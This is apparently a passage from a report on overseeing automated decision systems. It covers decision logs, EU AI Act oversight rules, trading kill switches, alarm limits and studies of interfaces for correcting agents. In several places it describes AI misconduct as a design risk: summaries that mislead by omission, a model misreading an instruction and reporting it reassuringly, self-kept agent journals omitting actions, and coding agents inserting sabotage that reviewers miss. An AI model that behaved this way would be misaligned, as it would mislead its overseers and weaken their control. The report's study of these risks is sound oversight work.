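| Reason for flag | Request contradicts delivery record |
| Shown to the overseer | Order, amount, customer's reason, time of scan |
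| Time on screen | 4.2 seconds, from 10:15:31 |
| Overseer's action | Refusal upheld, employee 7 |
| Reversal | Paid on 25 March by employee 12; courier's photograph shows the parcel in a shared hallway |

The log keeps the inputs as they stood on 4 March because the courier might correct the scan later, and an auditor who looked it up in June would then judge the decision on facts the system never had. The version numbers let the auditor run the case through the same rule again. The auditor can also check the confidence figures on a sample of refusals. If the figures are accurate, roughly one in ten refusals scored at about 0.9 should turn out to be wrong. The reversal is added to the entry because the mistake would have disappeared from the record if employee 12 had replaced "refused" with "paid".

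At Brysbaert's average reading speed, an overseer can read about 17 words in the 4.2 seconds the case was on screen, so they cannot have read a long complaint. A long viewing time would be much weaker evidence that they had read it, since a case can stay open while the overseer answers the phone.

Suppose the auditor asks a language model what happened, and it replies: "The system refused a £40 refund because the courier had confirmed delivery. The overseer reviewed the delivery evidence and upheld the refusal. The shop paid the customer after a complaint."

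The auditor wants to know whether the overseer knew, when upholding the refusal, that nobody had signed for the parcel. The log shows that the screen did not display the signature, so the overseer could not have known from it. The shop should add a signature column to the screen, and the overseer did nothing unusual. The summary's phrase "reviewed the delivery evidence" sounds as if the overseer had seen all of it, so an auditor with only the summary would probably blame the overseer and might never learn that the signature was missing. The auditor can also use the log to list every other refusal in which the signature was empty and the screen did not show it. Finding those cases from summaries would mean reading them one by one, and most would leave out the signature.

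### Transcripts and summaries

A transcript records the exact words the overseer and the system exchanged, and it can include evidence that no table has a column for. If the overseer had asked whether anyone signed for the parcel, the question would show what they suspected and when, and the answer would show what they learned. A reason in the overseer's own words is also more useful to an auditor than one picked from a list, such as the "Will monitor" that doctors often select when they override a drug alert, though people can still write down a reason that isn't the real one. If the assistant drafted the reason and the overseer only pressed send, the log has to record that, or the auditor will mistake a language model's reasoning for a person's.

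The transcript also has to include the answer as it appeared, the records the assistant looked up, and the model version. Asking the same question months later won't reliably reproduce what the overseer read, because the model may have changed. Even the same model can change its answer when someone challenges it, as a participant in the factory study found.

Cheng, Cheng and Siu (2026), in *Toward Safe and Responsible AI Agents*, propose that the environment an AI agent runs in should automatically keep journals of the agent's activity. An agent that wrote its own journal could leave out an action or describe it wrongly. Their paper presents a conceptual framework and does not test such journals.

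A summary can mislead by omission even if every sentence is accurate. The three sentences about the kettle leave out the rule's version, the confidence score, the empty signature and the viewing time. How often a model also invents something depends on the model, the log and the instructions, so the shop would have to measure it. An auditor could compare 300 summaries with their log entries, which would take five hours at a minute each. If none contained an error, the rule of three would put the true rate below about 1%. Even at 1%, a system that summarised all 105 flagged cases each hour would produce about one false account an hour. The shop would have to repeat the test whenever it changed the model.

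### The EU AI Act

Most duties in the European Union's AI Act apply to "high-risk" systems. Annex III lists high-risk uses, such as assessing whether people are creditworthy. Annex I covers AI in products that already fall under EU safety law, such as medical devices. Annex III does not list refund systems, so a shop using one would not have to follow these rules, but a lender using a system like the one in the loan experiment probably would.

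The European Commission's *Article 12*, the provision on records, requires high-risk systems to be technically capable of recording events automatically throughout their lifetime. The records must help people identify situations in which a system may present a risk or has changed substantially, follow its performance after it goes on the market, and monitor it in use. appliedAI Institute's *Record-Keeping*, an engineering guide, translates these purposes into a log of every output, with unique identifiers for the training data and for the process that built the model. These identifiers let an auditor trace a bad decision back to the data behind it.

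Article 12 specifies log fields only for certain biometric systems, such as those that search for a face in a database. Their logs must contain the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match, and the identity of the people who verified the result. If the kettle entry followed that list, it would keep the overseer's number but could omit the line on what the screen showed, even though that line answered the auditor's question.

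*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* (2026) argues that where people and AI share high-risk work, logs of inputs, outputs, errors and model versions do not satisfy Article 12. Many serious failures in such work come from confusion over who was responsible for what, or from how people exercised oversight, and system event logs miss these. The paper proposes a minimum record of the interaction between people and the AI. Article 12 does not explicitly require such a record, but its wording allows that reading, since someone monitoring a system in use needs to know what its overseers did.

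*Obligations on providers*, by the law firm Taylor Wessing, gives six months as the minimum period for keeping logs. It lists this under Article 12, although the period comes from other articles of the Act. Van Terheyden's dispute with Cigna lasted seven months from the blood test to the final reversal, so an organisation that kept its logs only for the minimum period could lose them before a similar dispute ended.

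Article 14 deals with human oversight. Providers must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use, in proportion to its risks, its autonomy and its context. As far as is appropriate, the overseer must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice anomalies
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
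- interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

For the biometric systems above, Article 14 also generally requires at least two people to verify a match separately before anyone acts on it.

Article 14 doesn't limit how many cases one person may review in an hour, or how fast the system may run while someone watches it. A provider could give the overseer every ability the article lists and still deliver a system that makes decisions far faster than the overseer can judge them. The "safe state" that a system should stop in can also be hard to define. If the refund system halts after telling customers that their money is on its way but before paying them, the shop has to decide whether to pay.

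In 2026 the EU postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to the products in Annex I, according to *Article 12* on artificialintelligenceact.eu, a web edition of the Act.

### Trading by algorithm

Trading rules are much more specific about speed. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) sets technical standards for investment firms that trade by algorithm, and the United Kingdom keeps its own copy in force. Different types of risk need different controls, according to one of the regulation's recitals, the introductory paragraphs that explain a law's reasons. The regulation therefore requires some controls before an order goes out, others during trading, and others afterwards.

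A firm's software must block an order before it reaches a market if the price, value or volume is outside set limits, and it must limit how many messages the firm sends. The firm can submit a blocked order only as a temporary exception, for a specific trade and in exceptional circumstances. The risk management function must verify the exception and a designated person must authorise it. The Citigroup trader, by contrast, could dismiss the soft warnings with one button, without anyone else's approval.

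The trading system must also disable itself after it has executed the same strategy a set number of times, and stay disabled until a designated member of staff turns it back on. Unlike an alert, this limit stops the trading even if nobody is paying attention. In the shop, a rule might suspend itself after 40 refusals in an hour for parcels from the same depot. That would have stopped the faulty depot rule before the 60th case reached the overseer, even if the overseer had not noticed what the cases had in common.

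While the firm is trading, the trader in charge of the algorithm must monitor it in real time, and so must a risk control function that doesn't report to the trader and can challenge them. The system must generate alerts within five seconds of the event. Five seconds is enough time for two or three refund decisions, or about 7,400 trades at Knight's average pace. The regulation also requires staff to respond "in a timely manner" and to have a process for acting as soon as possible, but it sets no limit in seconds for their response. Citigroup's covering desk received 284 alerts within six seconds, and nobody escalated them.

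The firm must also be able to cancel immediately any or all of its unexecuted orders at any or all trading venues, which the regulation calls "kill functionality". It must be able to identify which algorithm, trader, desk or client is responsible for each order, which lets it cancel one faulty algorithm's orders without cancelling the rest. Cancelling does not reverse completed trades, and it does not by itself prevent the algorithm from sending new orders. Separate provisions require the firm to have arrangements for shutting down the algorithm without disrupting the market, and to test them every year.

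The shop would need the same pair of controls. If it can cancel each payment for two minutes, up to 60 recent decisions are reversible at any moment, and a cancel-all button would recover those payments. A stop control would prevent new ones. An overseer who pressed only cancel-all would have to press it again two minutes later.

For later review, the regulation requires a surveillance system that can read, replay and analyse orders and trades in fine enough time steps. Firms must also compare their own trading logs with the records of trading venues, brokers and others, in real time where those parties supply the data in real time. This comparison can reveal errors in a firm's log that a summary generated from the log would repeat. Similarly, the shop could compare its refunds with its bank's list of payments every evening.

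### Singapore's guidance for financial firms

The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, has published supervisory guidelines on AI in general and a voluntary framework for AI agents. In its consultation, *Monetary Authority Of Singapore Guidelines For Artificial Intelligence (AI) Risk Management* (2025), MAS proposed that financial institutions keep an up-to-date inventory of their AI systems and assess each use for its impact, its complexity and how far the institution relies on it. Institutions would then set controls such as human oversight, monitoring and testing in proportion to that assessment.

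MAS issued the final guidelines on 7 October 2026. The Business Times' *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore's financial sector* (2026) reports that institutions must meet some of the expectations within a year and the rest by October 2028. The later group includes testing, monitoring and human control, according to The Straits Times' *Financial institutions must remain accountable for use of third-party AI tools* (2026). The inventory must name the people accountable for each system. Basic policies are enough for low-risk uses, such as summarising internal meeting notes. An institution should probably not treat a summary of the decision log as low-risk if an auditor relies on it, because although the technology is much the same, a mistake could harm a customer.

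The guidelines cover AI agents, but MAS plans to consult in 2027 on what further guidance agents need. In the meantime, firms can use Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime (SAFR), a white paper that MAS published on 3 July 2026 with eight companies, including HSBC, JPMorganChase and Visa. Baker McKenzie's *Singapore MAS publishes agentic AI safeguards for financial institutions* (2026) stresses that SAFR is neither regulatory guidance nor a supervisory expectation. SAFR is based on the premise that agents increasingly work "at a speed beyond practical human intervention", in the words of Rajah & Tann's *MAS Publishes White Paper for FIs on Developing Safeguards for AI Agents* (2026). It therefore puts an automatic checkpoint between each decision an agent makes and its execution.

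PYMNTS's *Your Bank's AI Agent May Need a Permission Slip* describes a checkpoint with four components. One confirms which agent is acting and what it has authority to do, another stores the rules that apply to it, a third checks the proposed action against those rules, and an audit log records every decision. In three of the four possible outcomes, the action runs automatically, runs with a flag for review, or pauses. In Baum and Laux's terms, a person who reviews flagged actions is a switch and a person who must release a paused one is a gate, so the same framework can use either, depending on the action. At the shop, the checkpoint could let a £40 refund run, flag one for £150 and hold one for £400.

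The audit log in this design has an advantage over one that an agent keeps, because every proposed action passes through the checkpoint, including those it stops. Tan (2026) reports in *MAS flags risks of using AI agents in digital-asset trading* that MAS has since released open-source software that implements SAFR. In November 2026, MAS also announced work on a "Know Your Agent" protocol, which would let a bank establish the identity, authority and mandate of an agent sent by a customer. The log could then show whom an agent had acted for.

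Wei You Pan, a technology executive at MongoDB, argues in The Business Times' *Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed* that banks need evidence of whether their human checkpoints catch material problems or only add delay. MongoDB sells software for storing such evidence, but his point holds for any bank. He cites a McKinsey finding that human oversight made up 70% to 75% of the variable running costs of a bank's customer-service agent. A log of both the proposed and final actions would supply part of the evidence, since the bank could count how often the person changed the outcome. The bank would still need to plant errors or audit a sample to find out how many problems the person missed.

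### Alarm limits in process plants

None of these rules limits how many alerts one person may receive, but process industries such as refining and chemicals do have such limits. The best known come from *Alarm Systems* (fourth edition, 2024), a guide by the Engineering Equipment and Materials Users Association (EEMUA) that is usually cited as EEMUA 191. The International Society of Automation has a related standard, ISA-18.2. The engineering company ABB lists some of EEMUA's benchmarks, and Chemical Engineering, a trade magazine, gives 12 alarms an hour as the most an operator can manage over the long term. *Lead process safety metrics alarm rationalisation*, from the Institution of Chemical Engineers (IChemE), defines an alarm flood.

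| Measure | Benchmark | Refund system |
|---|---|---|
| Long-term average in steady running | Less than 1 alarm in 10 minutes | 17.5 flags in 10 minutes |
| Maximum manageable average | 12 alarms an hour | 105 flags an hour |
| First 10 minutes after a major upset | Fewer than 10 alarms | Above 17.5 flags if errors surge |
| Alarm flood | More than 10 alarms in 10 minutes, for example | 17.5 flags on an average day |
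| Share of each priority | 5% high, 15% medium, 80% low | No priorities |

By these figures, the refund overseer works in a permanent flood. The flags arrive at nearly nine times the maximum manageable rate.

The benchmarks rest mainly on professional judgement. According to Chemical Engineering, the targets come largely from the practical experience of the companies on the committees that wrote the publications. Wilde Analysis' *EEMUA Publications* says that users of alarm systems wrote EEMUA 191 with input from Britain's safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE). ISA-18.2 builds on EEMUA 191, according to Siemens' *Setting a new standard in alarm management* (2021), so the agreement between the two does not independently confirm the numbers. In *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions*, HSE nevertheless recognises BS EN 62682, the British version of the international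 alarm standard, as relevant good practice.

HSE also credits one class of safety alarm, which relies on an operator responding correctly, with reducing a risk by a factor of at most ten. For a tenfold reduction, the alarm and the operator together must deal with nine in ten dangerous events. The testers in Anthropic's trial refused fewer than one in seven dangerous commands, which reduces the risk by a factor of less than 1.2.

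Many plants miss the benchmarks. In *Achieving Effective Alarm System Performance*, Reising and Montgomery (2005) found that about a third of the 37 refining and petrochemical operator consoles they studied met the recommended average of less than one alarm in ten minutes during normal operations. They concluded that the target was achievable, though not everywhere. The Energy Institute's *Guidance for optimising operator plant situational awareness by rationalising control room alarms* (2016) warned that meeting EEMUA's recommendations could mean cutting alarms by an order of magnitude, and that organisations struggled to do this without reducing operators' awareness of the plant.

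Averages can also hide trouble. According to *EEMUA 191 implications of revision 3 on KPIs*, the guide's third edition assesses steady running and upsets separately, taking the worst ten minutes of each day and averaging them over a month. That figure would be more useful to the shop than its hourly average, because it would reflect a courier strike. Alarms also tend to be given higher priorities over time. In a student thesis on one company's alarms, Hills found that the share of high-priority alarms averaged five to six times the standard limit. If the limit was 5%, then 25–30% of the alarms were high-priority, and operators could no longer use the label to decide what to deal with first.

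The plant figures do not transfer directly to refunds. At 12 alarms an hour, an operator has five minutes for each one, and often has to find the cause of a fault and correct it in that time while also running the plant. The refund overseer can judge a table row in six seconds, so 105 flags an hour take up only 18% of their time.

But those six seconds cover only the judgement. About 16 of the 105 flags are real errors that need correcting. If tracing and correcting an error took five minutes, each hour's corrections would take 81 minutes. Counting only the cases that require action, the overseer has about 16 an hour, which is still above the plant maximum of 12. Even a perfect detector would flag 18 errors an hour. To reach the benchmark without letting errors through, the shop would have to make the refund system more accurate or group errors that share a cause.

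IChemE defines an alarm as indicating a problem that requires the operator to act, and 89 of the shop's 105 flags do not meet that definition. This suggests that the shop could put ordinary flags in a work list and sound an alarm only for a pattern, such as five refusals in an hour from one depot. That alarm would be rare, and the operator would have a specific way to respond, by suspending the rule.

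### Which requirements a conversation can meet

The rules seldom prescribe an interface, and an organisation could meet some of them with a chat window alone. Others depend on software that has to exist whatever the overseer sees on the screen.

| Requirement | Conversational interface by itself |
|---|---|
| Record events automatically (AI Act, Article 12) | No, a transcript covers only what the overseer discussed |
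| Help the overseer understand and interpret the system (Article 14) | Partly |
| Stop the system in a safe state (Article 14) | No, it needs a control with a fixed effect |
| Raise alerts within five seconds (trading) | Only if a detector can start the conversation |
| Cancel some or all pending orders (trading) | No, it needs the same kind of control |
| Replay past activity (trading) | No |
| Check each action before it runs (SAFR) | No |
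| Document why someone made an exception | Yes |

Chat is best at helping overseers understand and interpret the system, because they can keep asking what an output means until it is clear. Article 14 of the AI Act also calls for overseers to stay aware of automation bias, and in the loan experiment people gave up more correct judgements with the language-model chat than in any other condition. A provider who offered a chat window to meet the first requirement would need to test whether it made the second harder to meet.

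A conversational interface that only answers questions cannot raise an alert, because the overseer has to suspect a problem before asking about it. If a detector starts the conversation, a message can arrive within five seconds, but a 60-word message takes another 15 seconds to read. An alert of four or five words beside a number is quicker to read, and control rooms ordinarily show such alerts in an alarm list sorted by time.

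An employee can stop a system by conversation if the assistant can operate the stop control. Typing a short instruction takes only a few seconds, but a model could take "stop everything for now" to mean the payments, the refusals, or both. The trading regulation requires firms to test their shutdown arrangements every year. A firm can test a button by pressing it, but to test instructions in ordinary language it would have to try the many wordings a frightened employee might use, and repeat this after every change to the model.

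## Prototype studies of interfaces for correcting a running system

A stop button halts a faulty refund system at once, but it also delays every customer with a valid claim. Most faults call for a narrower correction, which requires the overseer to know more about the fault. Researchers have built prototypes that let people edit an AI agent's plan, take over its work partway through, or follow several agents from one screen. They tested them on tasks that took minutes each, so how well they would work for a refund system can only be inferred.

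### Five forms of correction

The overseer of the refund system can reverse one decision, reverse a batch, change the rule behind the decisions, pause one class of decision, or stop everything. The time limits below assume, as before, that the shop has two minutes to cancel a payment.

| Correction | What the overseer must know | How soon |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse one decision | That this refund or refusal is wrong | Two minutes for a payment, days for a refusal |
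| Reverse a batch | Which decisions share the fault and which only look similar | The same limits |
| Change the rule | Why the rule fails, and what a new one would do to other cases | Hours, if the class is paused meanwhile |
| Pause one class | Roughly which decisions are suspect | Seconds to minutes |
| Stop everything | That something is seriously wrong | Seconds |

An overseer can pause a class of refunds without knowing what is wrong with it, but changing a rule takes a diagnosis. Knight's engineers acted on a wrong diagnosis while orders were still going out, and made their losses worse. So it makes sense to pause the class first, then investigate, reverse any wrong refunds and rewrite the rule while new requests wait. An unnecessary pause delays few customers if the class is small. If one request a minute falls into it, pausing it for ten minutes delays about ten customers, whereas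 stopping the whole system would delay 300.

### One faulty rule in three interfaces

Suppose the shop installs a new version of rule 14 at 10:00. The rule should refuse a refund for a missing parcel if the courier recorded a delivery. By mistake, the new version also counts the code "returned to depot" as a delivery. Only the Leeds depot uses that code. Every minute, the system wrongly refuses one customer whose parcel went back to Leeds, for a total of 40 by 10:40. In the same period it rightly refuses 12 other Leeds depot customers who had signed for their parcels. The average claim is £40. At 10:40 a customer phones to complain, and the overseer sees that the parcel is in the depot.

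With a table, the overseer first presses a button that holds all further refusals under rule 14. They filter the log for refusals since 10:00 on parcels from Leeds and get 52 rows. Checking ten of these takes a minute, and two or three show a customer's signature. Adding a filter for the code "returned to depot" leaves 40 rows. The overseer selects them all, presses reverse and confirms the total of £1,600 shown in a box. The correction takes perhaps two minutes if the table has a column for the courier's code. Without one, the overseer has to open all 52 cases, which takes just over five minutes at six seconds each. The table doesn't help with correcting the rule itself, which somebody else may have to rewrite.

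In chat, the overseer types "Undo the refusals from the Leeds depot and stop refusing them", which takes about 13 seconds at the average typing speed. The sentence doesn't give a starting time or distinguish the 40 wrong refusals from the 12 right ones. "Undo" could mean paying the customers or reopening their cases, and "stop refusing" could mean holding new requests or paying them all. On the widest reading, the model pays 52 customers, including £480 to the 12 who had signed, then pays every later claim from Leeds. A reply such as "Done, I've reversed the Leeds refusals" fits any of these readings. If the overseer then asks how many customers the system paid and gets the answer 52, they have less than two minutes to cancel the 12 wrong payments.

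A more careful instruction would limit the payments to requests refused since 10:00 with the courier's code "returned to depot", and would hold new ones for checking. Typing it takes about 25 words, or half a minute, and the overseer has to know about the code first. Chat may be the quickest way to learn about the code, since the overseer can ask what the Leeds refusals have in common.

In the hybrid interface, the overseer types the same careless sentence, but the system changes nothing yet. The language model turns the sentence into a proposed rule, a form with fields for the depot, the starting time, the courier's code, and what should happen to old and new cases. Ordinary software then runs the rule over the log and shows that it would change 52 refusals worth £2,080, 40 with the code "returned to depot" and 12 with a signature. The overseer removes the 12, changes the action for new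 cases from "pay" to "hold", sees the total fall to £1,600, and applies the rule. Typing the sentence and reading a 40-word preview take about 23 seconds, not counting a few clicks and the model's processing time.

The preview has to come from the log. If the model described the effect of its own proposal, it could misread the instruction and then describe the misreading in reassuring terms. Running the proposal over the log would reveal a misreading as a wrong number or an unexpected group of customers. The shop can check the permanent repair the same way, by running the corrected rule 14 over last month's decisions. If the preview shows changes at every depot, the correction is too broad.

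People can also confirm a preview without taking it in, as the Citigroup trader apparently did with $196 billion. The remedy suggested for that case, having people type the number they expect before they see the preview, would work here too. An overseer who typed 40 and then saw 52 changes would have a reason to look at the difference. An experiment would be needed to find out whether a preview prevents mistakes at speed.

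### Editing the plan of an AI agent

Two of the researchers behind the loan experiment also studied how well people correct an agent. For *Plan-Then-Execute*, He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025) recruited 347 people through Prolific to supervise a simulated assistant, built on OpenAI's GPT-3.5, in six everyday tasks, including exchanging currency, paying a credit card bill, setting alarms and booking a trip. They analysed results from 248 participants, excluding those who failed an attention check or produced mostly low-quality plans. For each task, the assistant wrote a plan in steps and then turned each step into one action. Some participants could add, delete, rewrite or split steps of the plan. Some could check each action before it ran, then approve it, comment on it in their own words, or replace it by choosing an action from a list and filling in its details. One group could do both,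 and one group only watched.

The researchers compared the results with the correct sequence of actions for each task. This was the share of tasks that ended correctly:

| | Assistant acts alone | Person checks each action |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant's plan used unchanged | 54% | 53% |
| Person can edit the plan | 47% | 56% |

None of the overall differences was statistically significant. Participants who both edited the plan and checked the actions took longer. The researchers paid them for an extra ten minutes, or about 100 seconds a task, in which time the refund system makes 50 decisions.

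The averages combine gains on some tasks with losses on others. In the currency task, the assistant had put two transactions into one step, but it could take only one action per step, so it always missed one. The plan could be repaired by splitting that step in two. Nobody succeeded with the original plan, and 10% to 13% of people who could edit it succeeded. In the trip task, the plan was sound, but the assistant usually chose an itinerary that did not match the request. Checking its actions raised the success rate from 3–6% to 22–23%. In the alarm task, the original plan was correct, and letting people edit it lowered the success rate from 95% to 75% when the assistant then acted alone.

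Editing could therefore make a good plan worse. When the plan was already perfect, the researchers' rating of it fell from 5 out of 5 to between 4.3 and 4.8 after participants had the chance to edit it. Checking the assistant's actions was more reliably useful, as He and colleagues also conclude. A person can spot wrong dates in an itinerary by comparing it with the request, but to spot a flaw in a plan they have to foresee how the assistant will carry it out.

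Involvement didn't make people's trust more accurate either. All three high-risk tasks began with a flawed plan, and between 79% and 97% of the participants who could not edit these plans said they trusted them to produce the right outcome. The researchers attribute this to the plans seeming plausible, because they had a clear structure and covered most of the request. Being able to edit the plans did not significantly improve people's judgement of any of them. People who took part in planning or execution also reported a higher workload and less confidence in the result. Claude Code's users reject about two plans in five, but that figure doesn't show whether they reject the flawed ones.

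Before an action ran, participants replaced it through the form 445 times and commented on it in their own words 91 times. People who knew what the assistant should have done apparently preferred to specify it exactly. The counts show a preference but not which method was more accurate, because the two may have been used for different mistakes and the researchers do not compare how often each one succeeded.

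GPT-3.5 was an old model when the study appeared, and current agents probably make fewer mistakes of the kind in the currency plan. Participants also could not return to the plan once execution had begun, so anyone who noticed the missing transaction then could not add it. Both facts limit how far the 56% figure applies to firms today. Even with newer models and plans that can be edited during execution, people may well still struggle to see a flaw in a well-written plan, because better models also write more plausible plans.

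### Adjustable algorithms

Letting people adjust a system can be useful even if their adjustments don't improve it. He and colleagues cite research by Dietvorst and colleagues on algorithm aversion, the tendency to avoid an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes. That research found that people are more willing to work with an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its output. An overseer who can change the £200 limit for flagging refunds might use a system that they would otherwise resist or work around.

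People can become more willing to use an algorithm without making more correct decisions. Overseers might accept more of a system's mistakes because they feel that they control it. The experiment with the assistant is only a partial test of this idea, since participants had to use the assistant. Being able to edit plans and replace actions had no significant effect on any of four trust scales, and it reduced confidence. Lower confidence might be healthy if people who look closely at an agent discover how much can go wrong. The results suggest that firms should not count on adjustability to create trust when people have to adjust each action themselves.

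Capping the size of each adjustment would reduce the damage from bad ones. The shop could let the overseer move the flagging limit between £150 and £250 without approval, with a preview of the flags each change would add or remove, and require a second person to approve anything outside that range.

### Taking over partway through

*Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes a system built by Microsoft researchers that combines several of these controls. Its agent browses the web, writes code and handles files while the user watches its browser beside a chat window. The user can edit the agent's plan directly or by typing a request, then starts the work by pressing or typing "Accept". They can pause the agent at any point, use its browser themselves, and hand control back. Developers sort the agent's actions into those that are always, sometimes or never irreversible.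 The agent asks for approval before every action in the first group, and a language model decides whether it must ask before those in the second.

To measure what a person could add, the researchers first had a second language model play the user on 162 questions from GAIA, a test for general AI assistants. The agent's success rate rose from 30.3% to 51.9%, although it asked the simulated user for help on only 10% of the questions. Some of the gain may come from answers the simulated user already had, because it had a person's written solution to each question, which often contained the answer. On 18% of the questions, the agent gave no final answer and the simulated user supplied one. When the simulated user was a stronger model with no written solutions, the success rate was 42.6%.

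The researchers then watched 12 people use the system for an hour. Participants ran three tasks at once: ordering a pizza, collecting recipes and comparing the prices of aquarium tickets. The study didn't compare the system with another interface, so it cannot show whether people corrected the agent better than they otherwise would have. It is useful because it recorded corrections that people tried to make and couldn't.

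Four participants wanted to go back to a step the agent had already finished, change it, and rerun the task from there, especially when the agent had made an error while they were looking elsewhere. In the refund example, this would mean changing the rule at 10:00 and rerunning the morning's decisions from that point. That combines a rule change with a batch reversal, which neither an approve button nor a stop button offers. It would work for the refusals in the log, but not for payments that have already left the bank.

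Four participants also wanted a third choice when the agent asked for approval, which was to change the proposed action. Participants in a study by He and colleagues had that choice and used it hundreds of times. With a plain approval prompt, someone who half agrees with an action must either accept it as it is or refuse it and explain separately. With the third choice, a reviewer could change a flagged £40 refund to £25 because the customer kept part of the order.

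Ten of the 12 participants changed a plan in conversation while the agent was carrying it out, but the changes did not always take effect, and one participant complained that the agent seemed set on its own idea. Three found it excessive to request a change and then have to approve the agent's revised plan. In the refund example, that second step protects the 12 customers' money, so an interface might reserve it for changes that affect more than a few cases. Eight participants complained mainly about latency, which could delay a correction that has to pass through the same slow agent that made the mistake.

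Noticing a problem did not always lead people to correct it. One person saw that the agent was taking aquarium prices from an unofficial website and said, "I'm just gonna trust it". A pizza order or a price comparison may not deserve more effort.

### Supervising several agents at once

Developers who run several coding agents at the same time are closer to the position of the refund overseer. In *ParallelPilot*, Long, Shi and colleagues (2026), also at Microsoft, interviewed 14 developers who did this regularly. They usually ran three sessions at once, and the most that anyone had run on their own screen was eight. They missed when agents stalled or needed an answer, and they lost track of which window belonged to which task. They could not read everything, since coding agents produce text about six to nine times as fast as an adult reads, according to research that the paper cites.

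The researchers added three things to the developers' existing tools: a screen for planning which tasks depend on which, a program that logs what each agent does, and a dashboard that shows which agents are waiting for a person. In a test, 16 developers each worked with and without the additions, and they completed coding tickets (small assigned tasks) at a 63% higher rate with them. On average, they also supervised one more agent at their busiest moment, and they said that keeping track took less effort. Fourteen of the 16 preferred the new setup to their own.

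The developers did not feel significantly more in control or think they redirected the agents more successfully. Long and colleagues conclude that making parallel work easier to monitor doesn't by itself make it easier to check or change. Their dashboard mostly addressed noticing, which also caused the longest delays in Cummings and Mitchell's aircraft study. With only 16 people, the study could have missed a modest improvement in control. It also measured control by the developers' own ratings, which may differ from how well they actually steered the agents.

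*AgentGUI* (2026) presents a graphical display for observing and steering long-running agents, and a small user study suggested that it makes their activity easier to follow. The paper tested steering with an automated manager instead of a person, and calls for experiments in which people steer agents live. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) measured whether people judge an agent's work correctly. People missed small but important errors in a wordy record of the agent's steps, and relied too much on the result if the process as a whole looked reasonable. The paper then introduces an interface with an overview that users can expand for detail. People found errors faster with it and were more confident, but they were not meaningfully more accurate.

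An interface that makes overseers faster and more confident but no more accurate has mixed effects. In the refund system, the time saved would shorten the queue, but the added confidence could lead the overseer to check fewer delivery records. A firm that evaluated such an interface by asking its staff whether they liked it would buy it without learning that accuracy had not improved.

All these studies involve a handful of agents working for minutes or hours. The refund system makes a decision every two seconds, so nobody could follow its decisions the way 16 developers followed their agents. A closer equivalent would be a dashboard with one row for each rule or depot. The rows would change slowly enough to read and would show which rules or depots need a decision from the overseer.

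### Pauses, first judgements and warnings

If a better display doesn't make people more accurate, the interface can instead make them think before they accept the AI's advice. Researchers call such measures cognitive forcing functions. One kind makes the person wait before answering, and another makes them record a judgement before the advice appears. He and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos that found these measures can reduce over-reliance on AI advice.

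The cost in review time depends heavily on the interface. With the 105 flagged refunds an hour and the queueing formula used earlier, a pause that the overseer has to sit through on every case would have roughly these effects:

| Added pause | Table: utilisation and average time | Chat: utilisation and average time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18%, 7 seconds | 73%, 93 seconds |
| 5 seconds | 32%, 16 seconds | 88%, about 4 minutes |
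| 10 seconds | 47%, 30 seconds | 102%, queue grows without limit |

An overseer who works from a table has time for a ten-second pause, but one who handles every case in chat does not. The pause adds less time if it locks only the button and lets the overseer keep reading. A ten-second lock then adds four seconds to a table row and nothing to a 25-second chat exchange, though it may do little good in chat, where the overseer is busy reading the system's reasons. With an approval prompt for every decision, even a two-second pause would take a full hour for each hour of refunds.

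Asking for a first judgement may add less work, because the overseer has to judge the case anyway. Suppose they look at the order and the delivery scan for six seconds, record "pay" or "refuse", and only then see the system's decision. If the two differ in 20 of the 105 cases and each of those needs a second look of six seconds, the extra work is two minutes an hour, which would raise utilisation in the table from 18% to about 21%.

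All participants in the loan experiment committed to an answer first and still often gave up correct ones, which shows a limit of this measure. No group skipped that step, so the experiment can't show how much worse they would have done without it, but it does suggest that the first answer needs some protection. At the shop, cases where the overseer and the system disagree could go to a colleague who sees both answers without knowing which is the system's. Based on the table, 20 such cases an hour would take the colleague about two minutes.

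Warnings take even less effort to add. The testers in Anthropic's trial saw dangerous commands without any warning, but Long and colleagues cite a study that comes closer to testing one. More than 100 developers worked with coding agents that inserted sabotage into the code, and 94% failed to detect it. When a monitoring program explicitly warned them, 56% still accepted the malicious code, and some said they hadn't thought much about the alerts. Detection and acceptance are slightly different measures, but the warning seems to have helped a good deal. The refund overseer's flags are warnings of this kind, and 85% of them are false.

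### Checking the overseer

Mitchell and colleagues propose measuring how well oversight is working, as well as changing prompts and working conditions. An employer could track whether reviews get shorter while the approval rate stays the same, or whether they fail to get longer when the agent's work becomes more complex. Either pattern may mean that the reviewer has stopped looking closely, or has become quicker with practice. The employer could also track whether the reviewer still asks for more information when the stakes rise, and whether the agent's summaries become more confidently worded and easier to skim as the reviewer tires. Finally, the employer could compare the agent's account of its actions with the raw log.

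Mitchell and colleagues did not test their proposals. They mark two of them as new and cite earlier work for most of the others, and the trials and usage records of approval prompts supply some further evidence:

| Proposal | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Automated checks before a person looks | Anthropic's trial: 89% of dangerous commands blocked, compared with 14% refused by people |
| Planted errors | The same trial used them to measure reviewers, but not to keep them alert |
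| Tracking approval rates | Yu and colleagues found a rise among code reviewers, which fits habituation or earned trust |
| Tracking review time | Earlier studies of AI-assisted decisions |
| A judgement before the advice | Studies of forcing functions, with the loan experiment showing a limit |
| Rotation | Earlier research on automation, including a 1996 study of how reallocating tasks affects monitoring |
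| Tracking requests for more information | None, a new proposal |
| Tracking the agent's style against the reviewer's fatigue | None, a new proposal |

One argument for using several measures together is that breaks, rotation, planted errors and audits don't depend on the reviewer's judgement at the moment of approval, so they keep working as that judgement declines. This is persuasive for breaks and rotation, which happen on schedule whether or not the reviewer feels tired. Planted errors reveal a decline, but somebody still has to act on it.

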